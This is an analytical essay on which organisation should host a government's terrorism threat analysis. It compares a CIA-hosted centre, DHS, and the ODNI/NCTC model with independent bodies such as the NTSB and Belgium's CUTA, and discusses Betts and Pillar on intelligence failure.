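These rules offered little protection against Tenet himself. If TTIC's analysts discovered that the CIA had withheld a report about a planned attack, their director would have to raise the matter with Tenet. As leader of the intelligence community, Tenet should order the CIA to hand the report over, but as head of the CIA, he would also have to take the blame for withholding it. Legally separating the powers of his two offices could not stop his interest in one from affecting his decisions in the other.

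Earlier experience gave senators reason to worry. Collins cited a House Intelligence Committee staff report that found centres under the Director of Central Intelligence often became purely CIA centres. TTIC's first director, John Brennan, was a career CIA officer, and the centre began work in the CIA's compound before moving elsewhere. Ridge replied that a later director might well come from DHS, the FBI or another partner.

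The CIA may not have wanted this dominance. Nextgov's *CIA, FBI wrangle over threat center* reported that just over a week before the opening, the FBI had still not named a counterpart to Brennan. Bobby Brady, the CIA's deputy chief information officer, complained about the delay and rejected the idea of a "CIA-run organization", fearing that the FBI and other agencies would not be involved enough. A host can come to dominate a joint centre because its partners are slow to send senior people, even if it would rather share the work.

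Ridge's distinction accurately described Tenet's legal powers and the chain of command below him. It did not make TTIC independent of the CIA's interests, because Tenet, as head of the CIA, would still hear the centre's complaints and choose its director. None of the witnesses in February 2003 could say whether he would misuse that position, since the centre had not yet opened. DHS would have had a similar conflict of interest, because it ran the Coast Guard and the Border Patrol, and a centre under its Secretary might have had to report that one of them had missed a warning.

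### A department that declined the task

England, DHS's second most senior official, told the committee that he would not recommend giving his department the centre. He said that analysing threats was "not our key mission", that DHS could not manage such an operation, and that taking it on would be a very large step, "particularly at this time and probably for years to come". Government Executive quoted him as saying that the work was "not our responsibility", but the printed record does not contain those words. He also told the senators that DHS would keep some analysts of its own.

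His testimony is weak evidence about where the centre belonged. He was there to support the President's plan and could hardly have asked for the centre in public, even if he had wanted it. But people who disagreed with him about the right host also thought DHS was unready. In *Terrorist Intelligence Centers Need Reform Now*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, James Carafano (2004) argued that DHS should take over TTIC, but acknowledged that the department lacked the experience, personnel and facilities to combine domestic intelligence.

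A shortage of experienced analysts seems to have been a bigger obstacle than money. Smith noted that the President's budget contained $829 million for the directorate, although this also had to pay for its work on infrastructure. Rudman said that analysts took a long time to train and that a new centre would have to borrow them, mainly from the CIA. If DHS had become the host, it would have relied on analysts from the agencies it was supposed to bring together.

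Putting the centre outside DHS made it harder for the department to fix its shortage of analysts. Shelby asked how DHS would attract qualified analysts if TTIC became the country's main centre for the work. An ambitious analyst would want to work where the best information was. Denying a department the task because it lacks analysts may therefore prevent it from ever getting them.

Carafano proposed merging TTIC, the DHS directorate and the centre that maintained the terrorist watch lists under the Secretary of Homeland Security. He also wanted the Secretary to review the other agencies' intelligence budgets and to set the education and experience requirements for the merged centre's staff. These powers would have made it harder for the CIA or the FBI to withhold good staff from the centre. They would also have let a department barely a year old examine the spending of much older and stronger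 agencies, which would have resisted.

Smith shared Steinberg's wish to connect analysis with the Secretary's duties but feared that people were underestimating how hard it would be to start the department. He would have left TTIC under Tenet for the time being and later moved it to DHS as part of a new domestic security service. Such a move gets harder each year as staff, networks and working habits become tied to the temporary host.

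By July 2003 the administration was describing a larger role for the department than England had in February. Ridge told Lieberman that the DHS directorate would keep a "robust capability for fully independent terrorism threat analysis". Its analysts would test the conclusions of others and produce competing assessments. This addressed the complaint that TTIC had left the department little of its legal mandate, but it revived Levin's concern about duplication and meant the government would need more of the analysts England had said DHS lacked.

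### How the dispute ended

By late July 2003, TTIC had grown to more than 100 staff, and members of two House committees were attacking it as a step toward more bureaucracy and less analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Question New Intelligence Center's Role*. DHS still had no authority over TTIC when Carafano published his proposal the following May.

The commission investigating the 11 September attacks then widened the debate by proposing, in its July 2004 report, a reorganisation of the intelligence agencies as a whole. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (2004) held its second hearing on the recommendations on 3 August. Later that month Bush ordered that NCTC replace TTIC, and in December Congress passed a law putting the new centre under a Director of National Intelligence who could not also run the CIA. Lieberman, who had wanted the centre in DHS, led the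 Senate's work on the law with Collins.

DHS kept an intelligence office, but its role was narrower than supporters of the 2002 Act had wanted. In 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, broke up the directorate and created what became the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Much of its work since then has been exchanging information with state and local authorities and private companies. The department built the local connections that Steinberg and Lieberman had valued, while NCTC became the main centre for analysing terrorism intelligence.

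### Whether such a department would overstate threats

Critics also worry that this kind of host will exaggerate threats. A department that the public judges on preventing attacks may suffer much more for missing one than for raising a false alarm. Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on other people. During a high alert in February 2003, officials suggested that citizens stockpile food and water and prepare safe rooms at home. Senator Frank Lautenberg told the committee that the government's colour-coded warnings were frightening a lot of people.

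American experience in these years does not show whether DHS was especially prone to exaggeration, because much of the analysis behind its alerts came from elsewhere. Brennan testified that a TTIC assessment had prompted the discussions that led the government to raise the alert level to orange in December 2003 (Nextgov, *TTIC*, 2004). If that alert was exaggerated, the exaggeration may have begun at TTIC, which DHS did not control.

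The head of an intelligence centre also has reason to fear missing an attack. Brennan promised Congress that if American lives were at stake, he would "ring the bell long and hard", according to Nextgov's *Congress questions intell sharing center* (2003). JTAC, inside MI5, has lowered the British threat level several times despite the same risk of blame. It is unknown whether a comparable centre inside DHS would do the same, because none ever had the chance.

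A department may also have reasons to play a threat down. It has to pay for extra border checks and answer to the airlines and ports that its precautions disrupt. A clear warning creates a record that critics can use if the department fails to respond. If analysts in DHS had concluded that terrorists could easily get through the country's ports, they would have been criticising work their own Secretary was responsible for. This conflict of interest is at least as serious as the temptation to exaggerate, and harder for outsiders to notice, because softened warnings, unlike frightening alerts, are usually not public.

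A government could reduce both risks by letting the analysts finish their assessment before the department decides how to respond. The Secretary could then reject a costly precaution but could not change the threat estimate, and a written record of the assessment and the response would let an inspector see which one had failed. DHS could have hosted a centre on those terms in 2003, but it lacked the analysts.

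## The case for a central office above the agencies

A centre under the CIA might have to report that the CIA had withheld a warning, and a centre under Homeland Security might have to criticise the department's own Border Patrol. Supporters of a central office think a government can avoid both conflicts by choosing a host that neither collects intelligence nor runs operations. Such a host has no informants to protect and no old investigations to defend, so it gains nothing if its analysts prefer a CIA report to an FBI report.

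They also argue that a central office can make rival agencies share information. If the FBI refuses to give the CIA a file, the refusal may stand because the two agencies are equals. An office above both can order the FBI to hand the file over, or take the dispute to the president or prime minister. A university institute would also be neutral, but it would have no authority over the FBI.

### What the 9/11 Commission proposed

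*How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's July 2004 report, applied this reasoning to terrorism. The commissioners regularly asked witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" In each case they had studied, no one was firmly in charge and able to draw on intelligence from across the government, assign tasks to the agencies and check the results.

The commissioners distinguished cooperation from joint action. When agencies cooperate, one defines the problem and asks the others for help. In joint action, people from several agencies define the problem together from the start, which also changes the options they consider.

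The commissioners also worried that there were too few experienced analysts to staff all the government's terrorism analysis units. The Terrorist Threat Integration Center, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Homeland Security each had one, and the FBI was building another. The commissioners wanted a new centre, NCTC, to absorb many of the analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

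The 9/11 Commission Report illustrates its plan for a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) with an invented case. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, learns that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. NCTC's analysts work out who he is and where he may go next. Its planners then ask the CIA to follow him abroad, Homeland Security to watch the border and the FBI to prepare for his arrival. They track the case until it ends. An agency head who objects can take the matter to the National Security Council and the President.

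The White House's national security staff was already trying to do some of this work. It had grown by half since the attacks, but the commissioners found it consumed by daily threat reports and meetings. They wanted NCTC to take over the joint planning and leave policy to the White House. They still wanted the centre to report to a new national intelligence director in the Executive Office of the President.

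The commissioners admitted that their plan might concentrate too much power in one place. Todd Masse of the Congressional Research Service reported in *The 9/11 Commission and a National Counterterrorism Center* (2004) that some critics also feared a single centre would encourage groupthink, in which people under pressure strengthen the evidence for the group's conclusion and discount the rest. A central office can also do little about an agency that neglects its own work, and Masse noted that in some of the commission's ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, the CIA or the FBI alone had failed to act.

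### Two reporting lines

President Bush accepted the idea of NCTC in August 2004 but refused to put it in the Executive Office. That December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which placed NCTC in the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and gave NCTC's director two superiors.

The NCTC director answers to the DNI for the centre's budget, programmes and intelligence analysis, such as an assessment that a group in Yemen intends to bomb an airliner. The director answers directly to the President on the planning and progress of joint counterterrorism operations, other than intelligence operations. A plan for the State Department to review visas while Homeland Security tightens airport screening falls under the President, because the DNI has no command over either department. NCTC may assign such tasks, but the Act forbids it to direct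 how an agency carries them out.

If an agency disputes an assignment, the Director of National Intelligence decides, and the agency's head can appeal to the President. The central office therefore has only as much authority over a powerful agency as the President will support.

Slick records that, soon after the Act passed, a presidential commission on weapons intelligence doubted whether one person should hold both an intelligence role and a policy role. The commission also warned that national centres discouraged competing analysis and provoked turf battles. Slick thought the double reporting line had probably caused more friction than it was worth. NCTC's planners never had full access to information about CIA and military activities. The White House kept control of the response to serious threats because no president could risk delegating it.

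### Borrowed analysts

NCTC relies heavily on staff lent by other agencies, as the commission intended. The commission wanted NCTC's head to evaluate these staff, so that a good performance review would not depend only on the agency that had lent them. It also wanted the head to have a say in who ran the counterterrorism units at the CIA and the FBI, but Congress did not grant that power.

The commission's model was a 1986 law that required military officers to serve outside their own branch to be promoted. The 2004 Act allowed the DNI to set a similar condition for intelligence staff, under a system now called joint duty. This gives a CIA analyst who wants promotion a reason to spend two years at NCTC, even if the CIA would rather keep him.

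Joint duty did not remove the agencies' objections. When the CIA had to lend experienced officers to the new centre, it was hunting al-Qaeda's leaders, trying to stop further attacks and supporting the war in Iraq. Its own Counterterrorist Center was already doing much of the analysis that the borrowed officers would do. The quarrel ended after Michael Hayden, the deputy DNI, became head of the CIA in 2006. Both sides trusted him, Slick writes, and he settled the division of work by decree. The settlement seems to have owed more to Hayden's reputation and his new command of the CIA than to the DNI's authority over the agency.

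Secondees also make a central office easy to shrink. In June 2026 Bill Pulte, the acting DNI, sent 45 officials who were on joint duty back to their home agencies, as Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026) reported in *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*. He did not have to dismiss them, because other agencies employed them. He left NCTC's staff alone, although many people had expected the center to be a main target.

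### The attempted airliner bombing of 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria the month before, and the embassy had passed the warning to NCTC, among others. Abdulmutallab still kept his American visa and was not on the no-fly list.

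In May 2010 the Senate Intelligence Committee published an unclassified account that listed 14 points of failure, several of which concerned how the government had organised the work. No agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, even though Congress had made NCTC the main organisation for analysing them. The committee also found that NCTC's organisation and use of resources did not suit its missions. Analysts across the government lacked adequate tools for searching their many databases. The standard for adding a name to the watch lists, or officials' strict reading of it, had kept Abdulmutallab off them.

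Other failures were mistakes in everyday work:

- The State Department did not revoke Abdulmutallab's visa.
- One part of the CIA did not search databases that contained reports about him, and another searched for his name too narrowly.
- The CIA did not circulate some important reporting until after the attack.
- A wrongly configured computer profile kept FBI analysts from seeing relevant reports.
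- NCTC's watch-list staff did not look for more information after the father's warning.
- Analysts at both NCTC and the CIA failed to connect that warning with other intelligence about the plot.

A different host would not have fixed the FBI's computer profile or made a CIA analyst search more carefully. But none of NCTC's staff treated following up the warning as their job, and this is more damaging to the case for a central office because the 9/11 Commission had designed NCTC to take the lead. Information sharing had improved since January 2000, when the CIA failed to put Khalid al-Midhar on the watch list, and this time NCTC had the warning.

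The aftermath also showed that the reform had done little to reduce rivalry. Slick describes targeted leaks that exposed tension among the DNI, the CIA's director, NCTC's director and counterterrorism officials at the White House.

### A similar centre for cyber threats

In February 2015 the Obama administration announced the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), modelled on NCTC. Lisa Monaco, the President's homeland security adviser, said it would combine and analyse the government's intelligence on cyber threats. It would not collect information or take over the work of the existing cyber centres at Homeland Security, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA.

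Those centres were the reason for putting CTIIC in ODNI, but they also gave people reason to doubt that it was needed. In *Q&A*, an article for the Heritage Foundation's news site, Bucci, Rosenzweig and Inserra (2015) thought that ODNI was "probably" the right host because it had no operational mandate of its own. CTIIC could also use the buildings and networks that ODNI had developed for NCTC. But they acknowledged that another layer of bureaucracy might be cumbersome. Melissa Hathaway, who had led work on cyber policy at the White House, told the Washington Post that the government should make its existing organisations more effective instead of adding to them.

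The agencies were slow to agree about the attack on Sony Pictures. Supporters of a central office thought this showed that somebody had to bring the agencies' analysis together. A sceptic could answer that the President already had the power to make them agree.

Much of the evidence also lay outside the government. Companies own the networks that hackers attack, and many choose not to report what they find. The DNI can press the FBI to share a file but has no such authority over a bank. Slick therefore advised the government not to expect too much of CTIIC's assessments.

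### The reorganisation of August 2025

ODNI had grown well beyond early expectations. Steven Cash, a former CIA and Homeland Security official, told NPR that it was originally meant to be "very small", according to Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). Cash now leads a group of former officials who are highly critical of President Trump, so the complaint is not limited to Trump's supporters.

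On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced "ODNI 2.0", a plan to cut the office by more than 40 per cent by the end of September. ODNI (2025) said the office had become bloated and inefficient, and that leaks and politicisation were widespread in the intelligence agencies. Figures in Nextgov/FCW's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025) suggest a smaller cut of about 35 per cent since January, from slightly under 2,000 staff to roughly 1,300.

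The plan moved the core work of three joint centres into other parts of ODNI, mainly the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* lists the following reasons and savings.

| Centre | ODNI's main reason | Claimed annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | The National Intelligence Council already monitors cyber threats, and many other bodies coordinate cyber policy | $10 million |
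| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | The council already monitors the spread of weapons, and global health lies outside ODNI's core mission | $29 million |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Other ODNI units already monitor foreign influence, and the previous administration used the centre to justify censorship | At least $7 million |

The three savings total about $46 million, less than 7 per cent of the $700 million a year that Gabbard expected the whole plan to save. The case for absorbing the centres therefore depends much more on duplication and the charge of censorship than on money.

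Critics replied that CTIIC provided services that nobody else did. *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, described a single contract through which the centre gave every federal agency access to commercial threat reports. CTIIC also organised monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. ODNI said that the National Intelligence Council monitors cyber threats, but the council writes assessments and could cover the same threats without providing either service. The article also rejected the charge of censorship and credited the influence centre with exposing Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations during the 2024 election campaign.

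CTIIC had little legal protection. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber defence, recommended writing the centre into law. Congress increased the centre's funding but didn't pass such a law, so lawmakers had fewer ways to resist Gabbard's plan. Even a statute would not have guaranteed protection, because Gabbard also cut back the centre on weapons proliferation, which the 2004 Act had provided for.

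### ODNI in late 2026

It is unclear how much of CTIIC's work survives inside the units that took it over. The National Intelligence Council, which was supposed to make the centre unnecessary, has weakened. The CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025, according to *‘Little lily pads’*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of countries such as Iran and Russia. Two people familiar with the matter said the council was producing assessments more slowly, although an ODNI official said output was close to its historic trend. The CIA said it "participates fully" in the council's work.

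Former officials called the conflict behind this breakdown one of the biggest turf wars in three decades. It began when Gabbard's office revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials, and the White House chief of staff had to intervene several times. A central office has powers, staff and a reputation to protect, even if it has no informants or border posts, and ODNI was one of the rivals in this dispute.

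NCTC also had trouble getting information. The Straits Times reports that the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with it for several weeks in late 2025, after NCTC's director at the time, Joe Kent, and his staff had tried to investigate the shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. FBI leaders told Kent that the centre was exceeding its authority. The account comes from two former officials, and the FBI did not comment. If it is accurate, an agency was able to withhold intelligence from a centre that had a statute, a Senate-confirmed director and a place above the agencies. The FBI may have been right about the limits of NCTC's role, but a dispute over one investigation interrupted intelligence for other work.

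Relations have improved since Gabbard left in June 2026. Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August, has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats, and a US official told Reuters that he values the National Intelligence Council. But support for a smaller office remains strong among Republicans in Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed in 2025 to limit the office to 650 full-time staff. In June 2026 he argued that large numbers of secondees should return to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees accepted that "responsible reductions" were possible but warned that large cuts could endanger ODNI's mission.

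### Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

Britain has had a central body for much longer. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) was founded in 1936 and at first served the military chiefs of staff. In 1957 it moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. Its members include the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ and senior officials from departments such as defence and foreign affairs.

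A separate assessment staff in the Cabinet Office writes most of the committee's papers. Many of its analysts are on loan from departments and agencies. An analyst drafts a paper from secret and open sources, then specialists from across the government meet to challenge it. The revised paper usually goes to the full committee, whose members agree the final judgement before ministers receive it.

The JIC relies less than NCTC on the power to give orders. The head of MI6 sits on the committee and shares responsibility for its conclusions, which is a reason to share intelligence with it. But this arrangement also means that the agencies help approve the assessments of the office that is supposed to stand above them. If MI6 has trusted a source too much, its chief is present when the committee discusses the paper. Members may also agree on wording that hides a real disagreement.

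The committee includes intelligence chiefs and officials who advise on policy. The policy officials know which decisions ministers are about to make, so the analysts can answer questions that matter. But those officials may have spent months defending a policy that the next assessment could undermine.

Some joint assessment takes place outside the Cabinet Office. The JIC takes a broader view of terrorism than JTAC, whose analysts can stay near MI5's investigators while the centre of government questions their conclusions. This division does not guarantee better judgement at the centre. In March 2005, for example, the JIC took a mistaken view of suicide attacks in Europe.

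### Closeness to political leaders

The main objection to a central office is that it is closest to the people who lead the government. The JIC works in the prime minister's support department. After the intelligence failure on Iraq, the Butler Review recommended that the JIC's chair be someone who had experience of dealing with ministers and was demonstrably beyond influence, and so probably in their last job. A chair who wants no further promotion has less reason to please the prime minister.

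The DNI has no comparable protection, because the President appoints the DNI with Senate approval and can dismiss him or her at any time. In 2025, Gabbard used her authority over ODNI's analysts to remove two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after an assessment contradicted Trump. She also closed the group that wrote ODNI's long-range forecasts. ODNI said the group's latest draft broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Poor standards would be a good reason to reject a forecast, but conflict with a president's priorities would not. Cotton welcomed the reorganisation because it would make ODNI "a stronger and more effective national security tool for President Trump".

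Kent's resignation from NCTC in March 2026 raised the same concern. He said that Iran had "posed no imminent threat" before the United States attacked it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top counterterrorism official Kent resigns over Trump’s Iran war* (2026). CBS News' *What to know about Joe Kent* reports that Gabbard, his superior, responded that Trump had reviewed the information and concluded the threat was imminent. An administration official said Kent had not taken part in briefings on Iran. Kent also blamed the war on pressure from Israel and its American lobby, a claim that a senior Republican senator denounced as antisemitic. His letter does not show that anyone altered NCTC's analysis, but Gabbard's response defended the President's conclusion without giving her own analysts' judgment.

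The separation between analysis and policy weakened further in November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would run the office temporarily, in addition to his intelligence and AI duties. He would then oversee both the intelligence on cyber threats and the office that advises the President on how to deal with them. An assessment that American defences were failing could embarrass him as head of that office.

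Supporters of a central office can reply that presidents also appoint the heads of the CIA and Homeland Security, so moving the analysts to either agency would not take them out of politics. They can add that an office without close ties to the President would struggle to make the agencies share information. But needing the President's support also gives a DNI a reason to avoid unwelcome judgements, since losing it would make it harder to overrule the CIA or the FBI.

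## The case for separation, and the case that the host matters little

Some people think every existing host has something to protect, such as its investigations, its border posts or its standing with a president, so they would give the analysts a separate body with its own statute. Others expect little from moving the analysts, even to a body of their own, because they think most failures begin with ambiguous evidence and leaders who have already made up their minds.

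### An accident board leaves its department

The US Congress tried a compromise before it chose full separation. In 1966 it created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate transport accidents. The board was independent in law, but Congress put it inside the new Department of Transportation, which could handle personnel and budgets for a body of fewer than 300 people. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so the board would sometimes have to blame another agency in the same department for a crash.

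The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) reports that in October 1970 the FAA's two most senior officials asked for the right to revise the board's accident reports before publication. They disliked an unpublished report that gave the FAA some responsibility for a mid-air collision in which more than 80 people had died. The board refused. The committee thought the request had seemed reasonable to the officials because both bodies belonged to one department and shared a headquarters building.

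White House aides also interfered with the board's staff by pressing the chairman, John Reed, to remove the executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat. A former aide to a Republican senator took over the job under a new title. He had no experience investigating accidents, but he told the investigators that they were not independent and tried unsuccessfully to change the definition of "probable cause", the central finding in each of the board's cases.

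In March 1973 a department official warned Reed that the board's Republican members could face discipline over its next annual report. Reed told the committee that the dispute concerned only a passage about the board's place in the department, and that the official later told him to ignore the threat. But another member, William Haley, wrote that Reed had also passed on a request not to criticize the FAA publicly.

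None of the five members reported a change to an accident finding in their letters to the committee. The board had complained in its 1971 annual report of the appearance of dependence, which it considered nearly as damaging as actual interference. The committee agreed that appearance mattered as much as reality, because the public would not trust an investigator it took for an arm of the department. Democrats controlled the committee and had an interest in embarrassing the Nixon administration, but Reed did not deny the FAA's request and said he had not thought it serious.

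Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that no federal agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The committee's bill also made the board's safety recommendations harder to ignore by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer them in writing within 60 days.

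### How far a crash resembles a threat

Accident investigators and threat analysts both depend on organisations they may have to criticise. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes that the board relies heavily on experts from companies with an interest in the outcome, and that some critics wanted it to use government laboratories and universities more. Leaving the Department of Transportation did not end this dependence. The separate body that some people propose for frontier AI would depend in the same way on the companies that build the models.

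An accident investigation board studies a crash that has already happened and left wreckage, recordings and witnesses. A threat analyst has to judge what people may do next, and those people may change their plans if they suspect someone is watching. The board can publish most of its evidence and let outsiders check its reasoning, while a terrorism centre has to hide its sources. Investigators also know when there has been an accident, but threat analysts may never hear of a plot unless another agency tells them.

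The American example therefore supports the claim that a body should not be in the same department as the people it judges. It is much less useful for working out how to get secret information from agencies reluctant to share it.

### Belgium's duty to share

Many European countries have put their joint terrorism centres inside a security service. A comparison published by Comité R, the body that oversees Belgium's intelligence services, lists Denmark, Poland and Romania among them. Belgium had run a joint group since 1984, but according to *Who we are*, by the Coordination Unit for Threat Analysis (CUTA), the group had few partners and they had no obligation to give it information. Belgium tried to solve that problem with a law of 10 July 2006, under which CUTA replaced the group. CUTA opened that December.

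The *Projet de loi relatif à l'analyse de la menace* (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, 2006), which the lower house of parliament had passed in March, put CUTA under the joint authority of the ministers of justice and the interior, so that neither could run it alone. The director and deputy director had to be magistrates. They would serve five-year terms, renewable twice, and the government could remove them for failing in their duties if both ministers proposed it. CUTA would hire some analysts itself and borrow experts from the services that supplied its information. Parliament amended the law in 2022, so some of these rules may have changed.

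The law calls the agencies that supply CUTA with information "support services". At first these were the police, the two intelligence services, customs, and the authorities for immigration, transport and foreign affairs. They must send CUTA all relevant information they hold, whether or not it asks, and immediately if the director declares a case urgent. The government's original bill, the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi relatif à l'analyse de la menace* (2005), included a criminal penalty for any official who knowingly withheld information and so kept CUTA from doing its work.

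The bill also allowed exceptions for some sensitive material, including intelligence from foreign services and reports that might expose an informant. If a service invoked an exception, its head and CUTA's director would go through an arbitration procedure. For material from criminal cases, the director would deal with the federal prosecutor's office.

The exception for foreign intelligence mattered because a service usually needs the sender's permission to pass on a secret received from abroad. Koen Dassen, the head of Belgium's civilian intelligence service, State Security, warned lawmakers that it could not always share such material, according to a leaked cable from the US Embassy in Brussels (2006). His ministers replied that CUTA would operate like Britain's JTAC, with proper protection for secrets. The comparison did not really address his concern, because JTAC's analysts work inside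 one of the services that receive the secrets.

CUTA calls itself "completely independent" in its work, but the government sets its priorities. It has also taken on tasks beyond analysis, and now coordinates the national strategy against extremism and terrorism and manages the database that the services share. A body that coordinates a strategy has a reason to avoid concluding that the strategy is failing. Over time, a separate body can develop the kind of interests that its supporters hoped to avoid by separating it from a host.

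### Whether Belgium's centre was starved

The usual objection to a separate body is that agencies will not bother to inform it and ministers will forget it. In Belgium, two oversight bodies can check the first claim. Comité P, which oversees the police, and Comité R jointly supervise CUTA and examine whether the support services meet their duty to inform it.

Comité P and Comité R carried out two inquiries into this after the November 2015 attacks in Paris, which a cell based partly in Brussels had prepared, and the March 2016 attacks in Brussels. The first covered customs, transport, immigration and foreign affairs. The second, *Enquête de contrôle sur les services d'appui de l'OCAM*, covered four support services that the government had added to the list in 2018: the prisons, the Treasury, the office for religions and the National Crisis Centre, which decides on protective measures.

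The committees found that the flow of information varied greatly. In 2019 the prisons sent CUTA 2,223 items. The Treasury exchanged only 17 items with it and the office for religions 13, but their roles were narrow, such as freezing suspects' assets or checking clergy on the state payroll. The figures came from CUTA's own database, which recorded only what CUTA considered relevant. It is impossible to tell from them what a service held back, but they show that CUTA was receiving information.

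CUTA's assessments were also in demand. The Crisis Centre asked it for 1,159 assessments in 2019 and received 1,563. The Crisis Centre had not lent CUTA any staff, and both sides told the committees that it did not need to, because they were in constant contact and had offices close together. The analysts could therefore work near the people who used their assessments without answering to them.

Ministers also acted on CUTA's assessment in an emergency. When CUTA raised Brussels to the highest of its four threat levels on 21 November 2015, the authorities closed the metro, and schools stayed shut for days. The level was one step lower at the time of the bombings the following March. Turkey had detained one of the bombers, Ibrahim El Bakraoui, near the Syrian border in 2015 and deported him. Belgium's interior minister blamed a police liaison officer for not following up the case. A duty to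 share information has little effect if the official who holds the information doesn't realise it is important.

A former member of Comité R, interviewed for Van dhelsen's (2025) master's thesis, *Via une analyse de son cadre légal*, was more critical. The interviewee said that CUTA still depended on what the services sent it and that their databases remained unconnected, although the parliamentary inquiry into the attacks had stressed the need to share information. The interviewee added that foreign partners did not want their secrets shared beyond the service that received them. This is one anonymous interview, and the interviewee's claim that CUTA in principle holds no classified information is hard to reconcile with a law that requires CUTA's staff to have top-secret clearance. But the complaint about foreign secrets matches Dassen's warning of almost twenty years earlier.

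The interviewee also said that the federal police and State Security considered the Muslim Brotherhood a very serious threat, while CUTA did not. The interviewee concluded that the services had no common definition of a threat. The disagreement also suggests that CUTA can disagree with two of its main suppliers, which would be harder if one of them were its host.

Separation has not removed the fear of missing an attack, and a separate body can be as cautious as any ministry. CUTA raised Belgium's threat level from 2 to 3 in October 2023, after a gunman attacked three Swedish football supporters in Brussels. CUTA's *Annual Report 2023* explains that the level stayed at 3 partly because others might copy the attack. Its *Annual report 2024* (2025) records that the level did not change in 2024, although there was no terrorist attack in Belgium and threat reports fell from 332 to 287. The decision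 may well have been right, since the number of reports is a poor measure of how serious they are.

### Betts on why failures happen

The American political scientist Richard Betts gave the classic argument against expecting much from reorganisation in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He argued that in famous surprises such as Pearl Harbor and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the people who collected the information seldom made the most important mistakes. Analysts made some of them, but the leaders who received the intelligence made most. He concluded that failure was "political and psychological more often than organizational".

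His argument starts from the ambiguity of the evidence. In the autumn of 1973 Egyptian troops were gathering near the Suez Canal, which could have meant an invasion or another of the army's regular exercises. More reports may not settle such a question, because some will support each answer. An honest analyst will express doubt, and a busy leader is then likely to fall back on what he already believes. Moving the analyst to a different organization would not make the evidence clearer or change how the leader responds to doubt.

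Betts also argued that a reform aimed at one fault tends to make another worse. If analysts warn more readily, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and their readers may start to ignore them. Israel had mobilised at considerable cost in the spring of 1973, when no attack came, which made it harder to justify doing so again in October. Competing centres will produce a wider range of views, but a leader can choose the one he likes. A single centre gives a clearer answer but may hide disagreement among analysts.

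Britain's experience before the 2005 London bombings fits his argument. JTAC and the Joint Intelligence Committee had different hosts but drew on much of the same intelligence, and neither foresaw the attacks.

### Pillar on reorganisation as a remedy

Paul Pillar raised similar doubts about the American reforms of 2004. He had been deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center and later the senior intelligence analyst for the Middle East. In *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011), he argued that after a disaster the public wants to believe that someone can find and fix the fault. A reorganisation satisfies this wish because people can see it happen, whether or not the old structure caused the disaster.

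Pillar thought the 9/11 Commission had told its story selectively to build support for the changes it wanted, and had given the agencies too little credit for their earlier warnings about al-Qaeda. He also doubted the need for NCTC, because the CIA's centre already brought together officers from several agencies and a new organisation created another boundary for information to cross. He was defending a centre he had helped to run, but Slick, who had worked in the White House, also described years of friction between the two centres.

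Pillar's main example of leaders' beliefs outweighing analysis was Iraq. He argued that the Bush administration had decided on war for its own reasons and used intelligence mainly to win public support. If so, better assessments of Iraq's weapons would have made that support harder to win but would probably not have changed the decision.

In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), Pillar suggested giving the intelligence agencies more distance from the White House, with the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as a model. Its governors serve long fixed terms, so a president cannot easily replace them for giving unwelcome advice. On this point Pillar was close to the supporters of a separate body. He doubted that a new structure would make analysts much better at prediction, but he thought secure tenure could help them speak plainly.

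### How often failures happen

Even if intelligence failures are inevitable in general, they may be more frequent under one structure than another. Betts accepted that modest improvement was possible, quoting the political scientist Klaus Knorr, who hoped to raise the "batting average" of intelligence from .275 to .301. For warnings of attacks, that would mean 26 more successes in every thousand cases. Knorr's numbers were only an illustration, but if each case is a possible bombing, even a gain of that size would save many lives.

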